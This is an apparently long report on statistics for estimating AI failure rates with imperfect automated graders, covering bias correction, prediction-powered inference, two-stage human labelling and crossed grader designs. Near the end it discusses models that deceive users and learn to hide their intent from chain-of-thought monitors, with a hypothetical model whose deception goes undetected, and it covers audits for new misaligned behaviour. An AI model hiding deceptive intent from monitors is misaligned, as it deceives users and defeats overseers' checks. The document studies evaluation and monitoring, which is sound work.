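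Taking a majority vote over repeated runs can make the verdict less accurate, because voting makes the grader's most common verdict more likely, whether or not it is right. If a grader flags a particular failure on 40% of runs, a majority vote has a 32% chance of catching it with 5 runs and a 17% chance with 21.

Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B was a consistent but biased grader. Its verdicts were almost identical across repeated runs, with a consistency score of 0.992 out of 1. But the response in one position won about 69% of the time, even though every response appeared in both positions. The model's agreement with the correct answers on a harder benchmark was also among the lowest. Norman and colleagues recommend checking any highly repeatable grader for position bias before calling it reliable.

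### How much do the remedies help?

Changing the rubric's labels can help a grader follow an unusual policy. When Alloula and colleagues replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, the graders changed more than twice as many verdicts in response to the new policies, though still fewer than they should have.

In one test on 194 prompts involving recent slang or events, explaining unfamiliar terms also raised the average F1 score by 0.06. On a multilingual set, explaining regional terms gave no consistent benefit, probably because most of the graders could already interpret them.

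Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking whether a response contains a specific kind of content instead of whether it is safe. They didn't test this, but it fits Vishnubhotla and colleagues' finding that graders agreed more about refusals than about safety. For the pharmacy, "Does the answer tell the customer to check the dose with a pharmacist?" would probably work better than "Is the answer safe?"

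Using several graders helps most when their biases differ. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three graders, two of which had opposite position biases, and took a majority vote. Irrelevant changes generally affected this panel much less than they affected the individual graders, but apologies and order still influenced it. Almost all the graders favoured apologies, so there was little opposing bias to cancel the effect. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also chose the three graders using results from the same tests, which probably makes the benefit look larger than it would be on new data.

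Dev and colleagues found no benefit from using a panel of graders. On 32 edited agent records, their best panel of three was 90.6% accurate, the same as GPT-4o or Llama 4 Maverick alone. If three graders are each wrong on 20% of responses, a majority vote is wrong on 10.4% when their errors are independent, but on 20% when they all make the same errors. An evaluator should therefore measure how much the graders' errors overlap before paying for a panel.

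Having people review the responses on which graders disagree has the same weakness, and none of these studies measured how many errors it would catch. Suppose three graders each err independently on 10% of 1,000 responses. They will disagree on about 270, and all three will be wrong on only about one, so a careful reviewer could correct nearly every error by reading those 270. But if all three pass answers like "Our pharmacists suggest 10 ml", the reviewer will never see the 38 failures of that kind. To find them, the pharmacy also needs someone to read a random sample of the responses on which the graders agree.

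## Can a measured failure rate be corrected for grader error?

An evaluator who knows a grader's error rates can estimate the true failure rate from the share of responses the grader flagged. This can work when failures are common and the error rates were measured on the same model's responses. When failures are rare, a small mistake in the error rates can throw the estimate off by more than the true failure rate. Having people read the flagged responses and a sample of the rest usually takes less work.

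### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A grader's flags consist of the real failures it caught and the acceptable responses it wrongly flagged:

> flagged rate = sensitivity × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

> true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues apply it to automated graders. The formula's denominator is Youden's J.

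The pharmacy's grader flagged 8% of responses, with a sensitivity of 62% and a false positive rate of 2%. The corrected rate is (8 − 2) / (62 − 2), or 10%, which is the true failure rate on the evaluation prompts. The correction removes only the grader's bias, so to get the failure rate in real use, which is 8%, the pharmacy would have to correct the rate for each age group separately and reweight the results.

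In practice, the pharmacy has to estimate the 62% and the 2%, and errors in those estimates carry over into the result. If V stands for the variance of each estimate, then:

> V(corrected rate) ≈ [V(flagged rate) + (true rate)² × V(sensitivity) + (1 − true rate)² × V(false positive rate)] / J²

Suppose the pharmacist labels a random 200 of the 1,000 responses and finds about 20 failures, while the grader alone marks the other 800. The corrected failure rate has a standard error of 2.9 percentage points, so its 95% interval runs from about 4% to 16%. The failure rate in the pharmacist's 200 labels has a standard error of only 2.1 points, so the pharmacy would get a more precise estimate here by ignoring the grader's verdicts.

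Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate beats human labels alone, assuming the grader can mark an unlimited number of responses. If the grader is equally accurate on failures and acceptable responses, J has to be at least 0.71, and higher when the failure rate is far from 50%. They tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition. Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1 mini did meet the condition on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

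### Why false alarms matter most when failures are rare

Suppose the pharmacy now replays 100,000 old questions and counts only dangerous doses as failures. The grader flags 150 responses (0.15%), and its sensitivity is 90%. If its false positive rate is 0.10%, the corrected failure rate is (0.15% − 0.10%) / (90% − 0.10%), or about 56 per 100,000. If the false positive rate is 0.12%, the corrected rate is about 33 per 100,000. At 0.15%, it is zero, because false positives account for every flag.

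The grader's sensitivity affects the corrected estimate much less than its false positive rate does. With a false positive rate of 0.10%, lowering the sensitivity from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 56 to 63.

To pin down a false positive rate of about 0.10% to within 0.02 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the pharmacist has to label n safe responses, where:

> 1.96 × √(0.001 × 0.999 / n) = 0.0002

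This gives n ≈ 96,000, nearly as many responses as the grader marked. Even then, the false positive rate could be anywhere from 0.08% to 0.12%, and the corrected rate anywhere from 33 to 78 per 100,000. With 1,000 labelled safe responses, the pharmacist would expect one false positive, which is far too few to correct the failure rate.

Dobi and colleagues explain the asymmetry in their account of Pinterest's system. Dividing the error in the flagged rate by the true rate gives:

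> relative error = false positive rate / true rate − (1 − sensitivity + false positive rate)

Missed failures can never remove more than 100% of the true rate. False alarms can add any multiple of it, because the first term grows without limit as failures get rarer. These figures, worked out from the formula, are for a false positive rate of 0.1%:

| True failure rate | Error in flagged rate, sensitivity 90% | Error in flagged rate, sensitivity 50% |
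|---|---|---|
| 10% | −9% | −49% |
| 1% | 0% | −40% |
| 0.1% | +90% | +50% |
| 0.01% | +990% | +950% |

In the bottom row, a grader that misses half of all failures is barely distinguishable from one that misses a tenth. Pinterest therefore tunes its grader's instructions to minimize false alarms while keeping sensitivity above a set level. It also uses most of its validation labels on acceptable content.

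Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the flagged rate, or when the gap between the grader and human labels approaches the smallest change the metric is meant to detect. In the dangerous-dose example, the false positive rate is two-thirds of the flagged rate, so the correction would apply, but it is least precise in the cases where it is most needed.

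The validation sample also has to represent what is being measured. Pinterest measures views, so an error on a popular item counts for more than an error on an obscure one. If the grader does worse on popular items, error rates from a convenient set of examples will be wrong. Dobi and colleagues therefore draw their validation items with the same sampling weights as the main sample.

When violations are rare, grader errors mostly raise the measured rate, so Pinterest treats a sudden rise as suspect. It reruns the grader on the same items and has experts check the flagged items that contribute most to the estimate.

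### Reading the flags and a sample of the rest

The pharmacist could similarly read all 150 flagged responses. Suppose 50 of them contain dangerous doses. The other 100 are then known false alarms, so the pharmacist no longer needs to estimate the false positive rate.

The grader may have missed other failures among the 99,850 responses it passed. The pharmacist reads a random 10,000 of these and finds no dangerous doses. By the rule of three, the failure rate among passed responses is probably below 3 in 10,000, so the grader probably missed no more than about 30 failures. The overall failure rate is therefore roughly between 50 and 80 per 100,000.

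Two-stage labelling took 10,150 labels. The Rogan–Gladen correction needed about 96,000 to reach a wider range of 33 to 78, and it assumed 90% sensitivity. Two-stage labelling doesn't require knowing the sensitivity and puts a rough lower limit of about 62% on it, because the grader caught 50 of at most 80 failures.

The range applies only to these 100,000 responses. If the pharmacy wants the rate for all similar questions, it has to widen the range to allow for chance, because another 100,000 responses might have produced 40 or 60 confirmed failures instead of 50.

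Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the passed responses. If the pharmacist had read only 1,000 of them, the range would have been 50 to 350, and reading 30,000 would have narrowed it to 50 to 60. Each failure found among the 10,000 would count as about ten, so finding one would raise the estimate to 60 and the upper limit to about 97. Oversampling the passed responses that look risky, then weighting the results to correct for it, could narrow the range with the same number of labels.

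The precision adjustment in *A Coin Flip for Safety* is equivalent to stopping after the first stage, which would give 50 per 100,000.

Human mistakes can also distort the estimate. If the pharmacist wrongly marked one passed response in 1,000 as a failure, the sample of 10,000 would contain about ten false failures, and the estimate would triple from 50 to 150. Human reviewers can make such mistakes more often than that. On Pinterest's expert-labelled test sets, a single reviewer's false positive rate was 1.3 to 1.9 percentage points higher than that of a majority vote of three reviewers, so it must have been at least that high. Those sets may contain more borderline items than ordinary traffic does. A second pharmacist should check every apparent failure among the passed responses, which takes little time because there are so few. That check won't recover failures that the first pharmacist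 overlooked.

### Using the grader to adjust the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts with the failure rate in a random sample of human-labelled responses, then uses the grader to judge whether the sample was a lucky one:

> estimate = failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate in the other responses − flagged rate in the labelled sample)

Suppose the pharmacist finds failures in 13% of the 200 labelled responses. The grader flags 10% of those 200 responses but only 7.5% of the other 800, which suggests that the labelled sample contains more failures than average. With λ at 0.59, the estimate falls from 13% to about 11.5%.

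The number λ sets how much the grader's verdicts count. The original version of PPI uses 1. PPI++ picks the value that gives the smallest variance, which is 0.59 for the pharmacy's grader. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that setting λ to 1/J turns the formula into the Rogan–Gladen correction. The methods can therefore be compared directly. These standard errors use formulas from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, applied to the pharmacy's 200 labelled and 800 unlabelled responses:

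| Method | λ | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 2.1 |
| PPI | 1 | 1.9 |
| PPI++ | 0.59 | 1.7 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.67 | 2.9 |

As a grader gets worse, PPI++ moves λ towards zero and relies more on the human labels. Rogan–Gladen instead gives the grader's verdicts more weight, because a worse grader has a smaller J and therefore a larger 1/J.

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on human votes from Chatbot Arena for three pairs of models. They used 10% of the votes as labels and had GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predict the rest. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from PPI++ contained the true win rate about 90% of the time and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Rogan–Gladen's intervals always contained the true rate, but they were 0.76 to 0.96 wide, which is most of the possible range from 0 to 1.

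These judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Such judges can narrow the confidence interval from human labels alone by only about 1% to 10%, according to Chen and colleagues' formulas. PPI++ performed best mostly because it gave the judges little weight, so the test is stronger evidence that PPI++ is safe to use with a poor grader than that it saves much labelling.

PPI++ needs the labelled responses to be a random sample of the ones being measured. Rogan–Gladen can use a non-random sample, as long as the grader's error rates are the same in both sets. Suppose the pharmacist's labelled set contains 100 failures and 100 acceptable responses. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%, but PPI++ gives about 37% because it starts from the labelled set's 50% failure rate. In simulations that varied the share of correct answers in the labelled set, Lee and colleagues found that PPI became biased while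 Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased.

An evaluator can use this freedom to choose how many responses of each type to label. The best mix depends on how common failures are and which error rate is harder to estimate. For the pharmacy's original evaluation, the best mix would be about 56 failures and 144 acceptable responses, which would lower the standard error from 2.9 to 2.6 points. For the dangerous doses, it would be about 190 acceptable responses for every failure.

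Chen and colleagues' simulations covered failure rates of 10% to 90%, so they don't show how well PPI++ handles rare failures. The formulas suggest that random labelling would be inefficient when failures are rare. If the pharmacist labelled the responses to 10,150 of the 100,000 replayed questions, chosen at random, they would see only five or six dangerous doses, and the interval would run from roughly 15 to 95 per 100,000. Two-stage labelling gives a much more precise estimate with the same number of labels because it includes every flagged response.

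### Setting limits on a bad grader

Unlike PPI++, the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses knowledge about how bad the grader could plausibly be. It looks for the combination of failure rate, sensitivity and false positive rate that makes the observed labels and flags most probable, but only allows the last two to vary within set ranges.

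The ranges come from the labelled responses. If the pharmacy's grader flagged 12 of 20 labelled failures and 4 of 180 acceptable responses, the estimate of its sensitivity would have to fall between roughly 47% and 71%, and the estimate of its false positive rate between roughly 1.4% and 4.2%. These are 75% intervals, so each will miss the true value about a quarter of the time. Shen and colleagues accept some bias from these limits in return for less random variation. More labels make the ranges narrower.

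On a test of how often the model Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses, the method's mean squared error was around 9% lower than that of PPI++ and similar methods, which means the typical error was about 5% smaller. A version that groups responses by the grader's confidence and estimates each group separately lowered the mean squared error by more than 30% when there were few labels. Most of the benefit therefore comes from allowing the grader's accuracy to vary between groups.

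Rare failures remain a problem. Shen and colleagues show that when the method fixes the error rates at wrong values, more data doesn't remove the resulting bias. At a failure rate of 1%, a mistake in the false positive rate biases the corrected rate 99 times as much as an equally large mistake in the sensitivity. Narrowing the range for the false positive rate enough to help with the dangerous doses would again take tens of thousands of labelled safe responses, unless the evaluator had good evidence about the grader from elsewhere.

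The methods make different demands:

| Method | Labelled responses | Grader |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | Typical failures and typical acceptable responses, in any proportion | Same error rates on labelled and unlabelled responses |
| PPI++ | Random sample of the responses being measured | Can have any error rates |
| Shen and colleagues | Random sample of the responses being measured | Error rates inside the chosen ranges |
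| Two-stage labelling | Every flagged response and a random sample of the rest | Can have any error rates, but works best with few flags and few misses |

### When the correction makes things worse

Because Rogan–Gladen divides by J, it magnifies any error in the flagged rate or the false positive rate. The four graders tested in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had an average J of 0.06 to 0.14 on the hard cases. At those values, an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate becomes an error of 7 to 17 points in the corrected rate. The corrected rate can also be negative. If the pharmacy's grader had flagged 90 of the 100,000 replayed responses instead of 150, a false positive rate of 0.10% would give a corrected rate of −11 per 100,000. Software often rounds this up to zero, which makes a failed correction look like a finding of no failures.

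Fiedler recommends reporting J, with a confidence interval, before relying on any corrected rate. When J is low, the right response is to make a weaker claim rather than choose the formula that gives the best-looking answer.

When failures are rare, a grader with a high J can still give unreliable results. The grader in the dangerous-dose example has a J of 0.90, higher than any grader compared earlier, yet two-thirds of its flags are false alarms and the corrected rate is very uncertain. An evaluator also has to compare the false positive rate with the flagged rate, as Pinterest does.

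### Error rates borrowed from another model

Labelling is expensive, so it is tempting to measure a grader's error rates once and use them for every new model. Lee and colleagues show that this is valid if the grader's verdict depends only on whether the response is really a failure. But verdicts can also depend on a model's style, such as whether it apologises first. If the error rates come from model B, the corrected rate for model A is wrong by:

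> [true rate × (sensitivity on A − sensitivity on B) + (1 − true rate) × (false positive rate on A − false positive rate on B)] / J on B

Suppose the pharmacy tests a new assistant that fails on 10% of the evaluation prompts, the same rate as the old one. Because of the new assistant's style, the grader wrongly flags 4% of its acceptable responses, compared with 2% for the old one. The grader flags 9.8% of the new assistant's responses and 8% of the old one's, so the new one looks 1.8 points worse. Correcting both figures with the grader's error rates on the old assistant gives 13% and 10%, which widens the false gap to 3 points.

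Correcting two models' flagged rates with the same error rates divides the difference between them by J. This can't reverse the order of the models. If the uncorrected comparison favours the wrong model, the corrected one will favour it by more.

Fiedler simulated this with two models whose true accuracy differed by 5 points. (Fiedler counts a correct answer as a positive, but J is the same under either convention.) In one set of simulations, J was 0.3 on the first model and between 0.3 and 0.6 on the second. The uncorrected comparison was biased even when J was the same on both models. When J differed by 0.3, the shared correction was more biased than no correction, and its confidence intervals contained the true difference less often. In another set, J differed by only 0.05, but the shared correction's intervals still missed the true difference too often, even with a moderately good judge.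 PPI++, with separate labels for each model, produced intervals that contained the true difference close to the intended 95% of the time throughout.

Fiedler then tried real models, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two judge models read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with the final answer removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The answer key served as the true label. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 points more accurate. The table gives the estimates of its lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals:

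| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The shared correction put Gemma 3, the better model, far behind Qwen, and the true value was well outside its interval. Mistral Large had rejected 25% of Gemma 3's correct answers but only 1% of Qwen's. The correction applied the 1% rate to both models, so it counted nearly all of Gemma 3's extra rejections as real mistakes. It estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24%, when it was actually 77%.

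Using separate error rates removed the false confidence, but J for Mistral Large on Gemma 3 was only 0.09, so the intervals were too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but the size wrong. With judges this weak, PPI++ relies mainly on the labelled questions, and all of these estimates take their labels from the same random third of the questions. Gemma 3 may have done unusually well on that third, which would also explain why the two judges led to such similar estimates.

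Fiedler proposes checking whether J differs between the two models before applying the same error rates to both. This check would have detected the problem in biology, where the difference in J was 0.29 for one judge and 0.35 for the other, and both intervals excluded zero. On mathematics questions the check showed no clear difference, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 6 to 9 points when the models were practically tied.

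The check also can't detect a grader that is uniformly stricter with one model. If the grader's flag rate is 2 percentage points higher for both the new assistant's failures and its acceptable responses, J doesn't change, but the corrected rate is too high by 2 / 0.6, or 3.3 points. The pharmacy should compare sensitivity and false positive rate separately between assistants. This requires human labels for the new assistant, which removes much of the saving from sharing.

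### Zero flags from a weak grader

The correction fails when the grader flags nothing, as in a case Zhang and colleagues describe. The quality gate for their coffee-ordering agent flagged none of 100 conversations, although a reviewer found 23 defects in them. The numerator of the Rogan–Gladen formula is the flagged rate minus the false positive rate, so when the flagged rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the true rate is.

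Zero flags can still give an upper limit if the evaluator knows the grader's sensitivity from elsewhere. The rule of three then applies to the failures that the grader would catch, so the true rate is probably below 3 / (n × sensitivity). For 100 conversations:

| Sensitivity | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 15% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 3% or less | None |

The coffee company's gate could have a sensitivity of zero, so its clean record is consistent with any failure rate at all.

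A few flags from a weak grader are only slightly more informative. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if such a grader flagged 10% of conversations and caught about a fifth of failures, the true failure rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on the false positive rate, which they hadn't measured. They present this as an order-of-magnitude illustration, partly because their sensitivity figure counts recurring problems rather than individual conversations.

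An evaluator whose grader flags no responses can add known failures to the batch and see how many the grader catches. If it misses most of them, the lack of flags is very little evidence that real failures are rare. Planted failures may be easier to spot than real ones, so a good score on them is weaker evidence than a human review of a random sample of the responses the grader passed.

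## Can sampling limits be told apart from grading errors?

Sampling limits can only partly be told apart from grading errors. When a grader flags few responses, the flags alone can't show whether the model rarely fails or the grader misses most failures. Evaluators can distinguish the two fairly well by having people read some of the responses, but the result applies only to prompts like the ones that produced those responses.

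### Three explanations for a clean result

Suppose the pharmacy's assistant answers 1,000 questions and the grader flags no dangerous doses. This could mean that the assistant never gives a dangerous dose, that it gives one so rarely that none came up, or that it gave several and the grader missed them all.

If the grader raises no false alarms, the chance of seeing no flags in n independent responses is:

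> (1 − sensitivity × true failure rate)^n

| True failure rate | Grader's sensitivity | Chance of no flags in 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 90% |

The bottom three rows give the same result because the formula contains only the product of the two numbers. We can't use the flags to tell these assistants apart, even though one is 100 times as dangerous as another. A larger test doesn't help, because it only lowers the limit on the product.

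Reading passed responses helps find failures that the grader missed. If the assistant fails once in 100 answers, a pharmacist who reads 300 of the passed responses has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. If it fails once in 10,000, the chance is 3%. So 300 readings can rule out common failures, but they can't distinguish a rare failure from one that never happens. That takes many more prompts and a grader known to detect the failure. The pharmacy should therefore check the grader before paying for a bigger test. At the coffee company described earlier, a reviewer needed only 100 conversations to show that the quality gate's clean record was wrong.

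None of the four models that Williams and colleagues studied failed on the extremism prompts in OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, yet OpenAI's graders flagged extremism in 0.1 to 4.6 of every 100,000 responses in real use. Since the graders do flag extremism in real conversations, the most likely explanation is that the prompts no longer provoked it. But the flags could also be false positives, because a false positive rate of one in 20,000 would produce 5 flags per 100,000 responses even with no real failures. GPT-5.4's rate of 4.6 corresponds to about 32 flagged responses, so a person could read them all to check whether the failures are real.

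### One flagged rate, many possible failure rates

When the grader does flag something, false alarms add another unknown. The flagged rate depends on the true failure rate, the sensitivity and the false positive rate, so the evaluator has one equation and three unknowns. All of these would give the pharmacy's flagged rate of 8%:

| True failure rate | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
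| 0% | Any | 8% |
| 5% | 65% | 5% |
| 8% | 100% | 0% |
| 10% | 62% | 2% |
| 16% | 50% | 0% |

More elaborate statistics on the same verdicts don't solve this problem. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) considers a single judge that applies a rubric with a single wording. The judge's errors merge with real differences between responses and between rubric items, and no statistic calculated from those components can separate them.

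When two graders mark the same responses, the evaluator learns three numbers: how often both flag a response, how often only grader A does, and how often only grader B does. That is too few to solve for the five unknowns, which are the failure rate and each grader's two error rates. A second prompt set with a different failure rate adds three more numbers but only one more unknown, which makes six of each. In principle, the evaluator can then work out every error rate and both failure rates without human labels.

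The calculation assumes that each grader's error rates are the same on both prompt sets and that the graders make mistakes independently. Both assumptions are hard to defend in practice. If both graders pass every answer like "Our pharmacists suggest 10 ml", for example, the calculation will count those answers as acceptable rather than as errors by both graders. The graders in *A Coin Flip for Safety* tended to make the same mistakes.

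Human labels avoid both assumptions. They show which flagged responses and which passed responses are actually failures, so the correction formulas discussed earlier can estimate the true failure rate.

### Changing the grader or the prompts

An evaluator can learn more by changing one part of the evaluation while keeping the rest fixed.

Suppose the pharmacy has a second grader mark the same 1,000 responses. The original grader flagged 8% and the new one flags 11%. Both graders read the same text, so the prompts can't explain the gap. Apart from some randomness between runs, it must come from the graders. The comparison doesn't show which grader is closer to the truth, but the pharmacist can find out by reading only the responses on which they disagree, although this won't catch mistakes that both graders make.

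The pharmacy can instead keep the grader and change the prompts. With a sensitivity of 62% and a false positive rate of 2%, the grader flags 5.6% of answers about adults and 11.6% of answers about children. This gap of 6 percentage points is smaller than the true gap of 10 because an imperfect grader multiplies differences by its Youden's J (sensitivity minus false positive rate), which is 0.6 here. The comparison only works if the grader is equally accurate on both sets. If it is worse at spotting mistakes in answers about children, the gap will shrink further. It could even disappear, in which case the pharmacy would wrongly conclude that the assistant handles both groups equally well.

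Pinterest regrades the same items when its measured rate jumps, and it also tracks whether the mix of topics has changed. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, daily changes come more from grading decisions and shifts in topic than from sampling error. They say that a larger sample alone doesn't make the measurement more convincing when grading is the problem. Experts also study flagged items that attract many views on several days in a row, and sort them into ambiguous policy, a new kind of abuse, and grader error.

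### Crossing several prompt sets with several graders

In a crossed design, every grader marks every response to every prompt set. Suppose the pharmacy adds a set of questions in Polish and a second grader, B, with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5%:

| Prompt set | True failure rate | Grader A flags | Grader B flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, in English | 6% | 5.6% | 9.5% |
| Children, in English | 16% | 11.6% | 17.0% |
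| Polish | 26% | 17.6% | 24.5% |

Each time A's rate rises by 6 points, B's rises by 7.5. If both graders' error rates stay the same across prompt sets, the plotted points will lie on a straight line, apart from random variation. The pharmacy can check for a line without knowing any of the true rates.

If B catches only 40% of failures in Polish, it will flag 14.1% of the Polish answers, well below the 24.5% expected from the line. The pharmacy then knows that at least one grader behaves differently in Polish, but it needs human labels to find out which.

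The check can miss a weakness that the graders share. If both catch half as many failures in Polish as in English, A flags 9.5% and B flags 14.1%. This is close to the 14.4% that the line predicts for B, so the check would not reveal the problem. If the pharmacy then corrected A's figure using its error rates in English, it would estimate a failure rate of about 13% when the true rate is 26%.

A crossed design also shows whether to spend money on more prompts or more graders. Leaving out variation between prompt sets and in the wording of the rubric, a formula that Messing uses becomes:

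> variance of the reported rate = P/n + G/m + D/(n × m) + R/(n × m × r)

Here n is the number of prompts, m the number of graders and r the number of times each grader marks each response. P is the variance between prompts, G the variance between the graders' average flagged rates, while D comes from disagreements about particular responses and R from differences between repeated runs. If the prompts come in k sets, two more terms cover differences between the sets (divided by k) and differences in how the graders treat each set (divided by k × m).

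The grader term, G/m, doesn't contain n, so it stays the same however many prompts the evaluator adds. Suppose the average rates of suitable graders typically differ from their overall mean by 3 percentage points. Ignoring the two smaller terms, these are the standard errors for the pharmacy:

| Prompts | Graders | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.7 |

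With one grader, using 100 times as many prompts barely reduces the error. Adding three graders nearly halves it and needs only 4,000 verdicts. But averaging brings the result closer to the rate a typical grader would report, which will be too low if typical graders all pass the same kind of failure.

### How large is the grader component?

Messing's analysis of AILuminate provides the most relevant estimate for safety tests. He had three judges grade the same 141 responses and varied the wording of their instructions. Differences between the judges in average strictness, in how they graded particular responses, and in how the wording affected them together accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated safety rate. The figure was 68% to 83% when any one judge was left out, so the result wasn't due to a single unusual judge.

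More responses would reduce only part of this variance, because the judges' average strictness (43.8%) and their reactions to the wording (12.4%) don't depend on the number of responses. Even an unlimited number would cut the standard error of that design by only about a quarter. Messing projects that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

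These shares come from a small and unusual sample, in which about 94% of the responses were clearly safe and most of the variance came from borderline refusals. Judges would probably disagree less on a test with more obvious failures. Messing's model also doesn't account for a judge being stricter with some of the tested models than with others.

That possibility matters most when an evaluator compares models. A judge distorts the comparison if it marks down a particular model's style, but not if it is equally strict with every model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) measured this effect in a much larger crossed design that scored general quality instead of safety. Nine judges scored each response three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The responses came from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) answering questions from three public benchmarks. A slightly different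 group of systems answered a fourth question set, which Anand built to separate the systems better.

Anand's measure of reliability is the share of variation in the systems' average scores that reflects lasting differences between the systems. With one judge and unlimited questions, the highest possible reliability is:

> variance between systems / (variance between systems + variance from judges favouring particular systems)

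For MT-Bench, a benchmark of conversational questions, this ceiling was 0.60 with all nine judges and 0.80 with the six current ones, which exclude a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate. The smallest difference between two systems that one judge could reliably detect fell from 0.63 points with 30 questions to 0.54 with 80. If the number of questions were the only limit, it would have fallen to about 0.39.

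The size of the effect depends heavily on the judges' task. When they chose the better of two responses instead of giving a score, the ceiling rose to 0.99, although the response they saw first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points. MT-Bench's own scoring instructions also gave a higher ceiling than Anand's general rubric. Anand didn't test pass-or-fail safety verdicts, so these ceilings don't transfer to them. The formula's structure still applies, so adding more questions can't remove a judge's preference for a particular system.

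When Anand asked the judges to repeat their gradings, a technical fault caused the service that ran them to return saved copies of 99.8% of the earlier answers. If Anand had not noticed this, the study would have concluded that the judges were almost perfectly consistent. Anyone who repeats gradings could run into the same problem.

Other fields use crossed designs too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), for example, crosses judges, essays and repeated runs. But all of these designs measure how much graders differ, and graders can agree and still be wrong. Measuring accuracy as well would require several safety prompt sets, several graders and human labels for a random sample of all the responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* comes closest to this, with four graders, four models and five ways of prompting them, but people labelled only responses that another grader had flagged.

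### What a matching forecast can't show

If a developer uses the same grader to forecast a failure rate and to measure it after release, the grader's errors can cancel out when the two figures are compared, so the figures can match even if both are wrong.

Suppose a model fails 40 times in every 100,000 responses, both in a deployment simulation and in use, and the grader misses half the failures. The forecast from the simulation is 20 failures per 100,000 responses, and the same grader finds 20 per 100,000 after release. The forecast looks perfect, but users have received twice as many bad responses as reported.

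False alarms can make a bad forecast look good. Suppose the true rate is 5 per 100,000 in the simulation and 20 in use, so an accurate grader would show that the forecast was too low by a factor of 4. If the grader also raises 30 false alarms per 100,000 in both settings, the forecast becomes 35 and the measured rate 50, and the forecast appears too low by a factor of only 1.4.

These numbers are invented and aren't estimates of how well OpenAI's graders work. Williams and colleagues say that their rates are based on the graders' labels and that the graders, though validated, may be imperfect. Freezing the graders makes the test of the simulation fair, but the test then can't detect errors that a grader makes equally often before and after release. Williams and colleagues also divide forecast errors into environment error and prefix error, but this analysis has the same limit because the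 same graders supply all the rates.

Grader errors no longer cancel out if the replay changes the grader's input. OpenAI suspects that removing personal details causes its grader to mistakenly flag facts as fabricated. If this happens only in the replays, it will look like environment error even if the model behaved identically.

A grader's errors also don't reliably cancel out when two models are compared. In Fiedler's test on mathematics questions, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 were practically tied, but the two judges' uncorrected verdicts put Qwen ahead by 4.6 and 3.8 percentage points, and neither confidence interval included zero. A developer could therefore have forecasts that look accurate for two models and still be wrong about which is safer.

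This could become a bigger problem as models change. Williams and colleagues say that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its chain of thought. They add that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intent. Suppose a new model deceives users twice as often as the old one but reveals it in its reasoning half as often. The grader would find the same rate of deception in both models, and the forecast for the new model could still match the measured rate after release.

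Finding missed failures takes a lot of reading. If the grader misses 20 failures in every 100,000 responses, people would have to read about 15,000 randomly chosen passed responses for a 95% chance of finding even one. A second grader that flags responses more readily could help by picking out suspicious ones, as long as people also read a random sample of the rest.

### OpenAI's threshold with an imperfect audit

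The same problem affects OpenAI's prediction that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would appear in GPT-5.4's traffic at a rate above 2.86 per 100,000 responses. That threshold depends on the audit recognising any new kind that occurred at least 10 times among about 700,000 conversations.

Suppose instead that the audit recognises only some instances and has to recognise 10 of them before anyone treats them as a new kind of failure. The threshold is then 2.86 divided by the share recognised. As before, these shares are illustrations, not measurements of OpenAI's audit:

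| Share of instances recognised | Threshold after release, per 100,000 | Threshold for 200,000 replays, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.9 | 10 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 20 |
| 20% | 14 | 50 |
| 10% | 29 | 100 |

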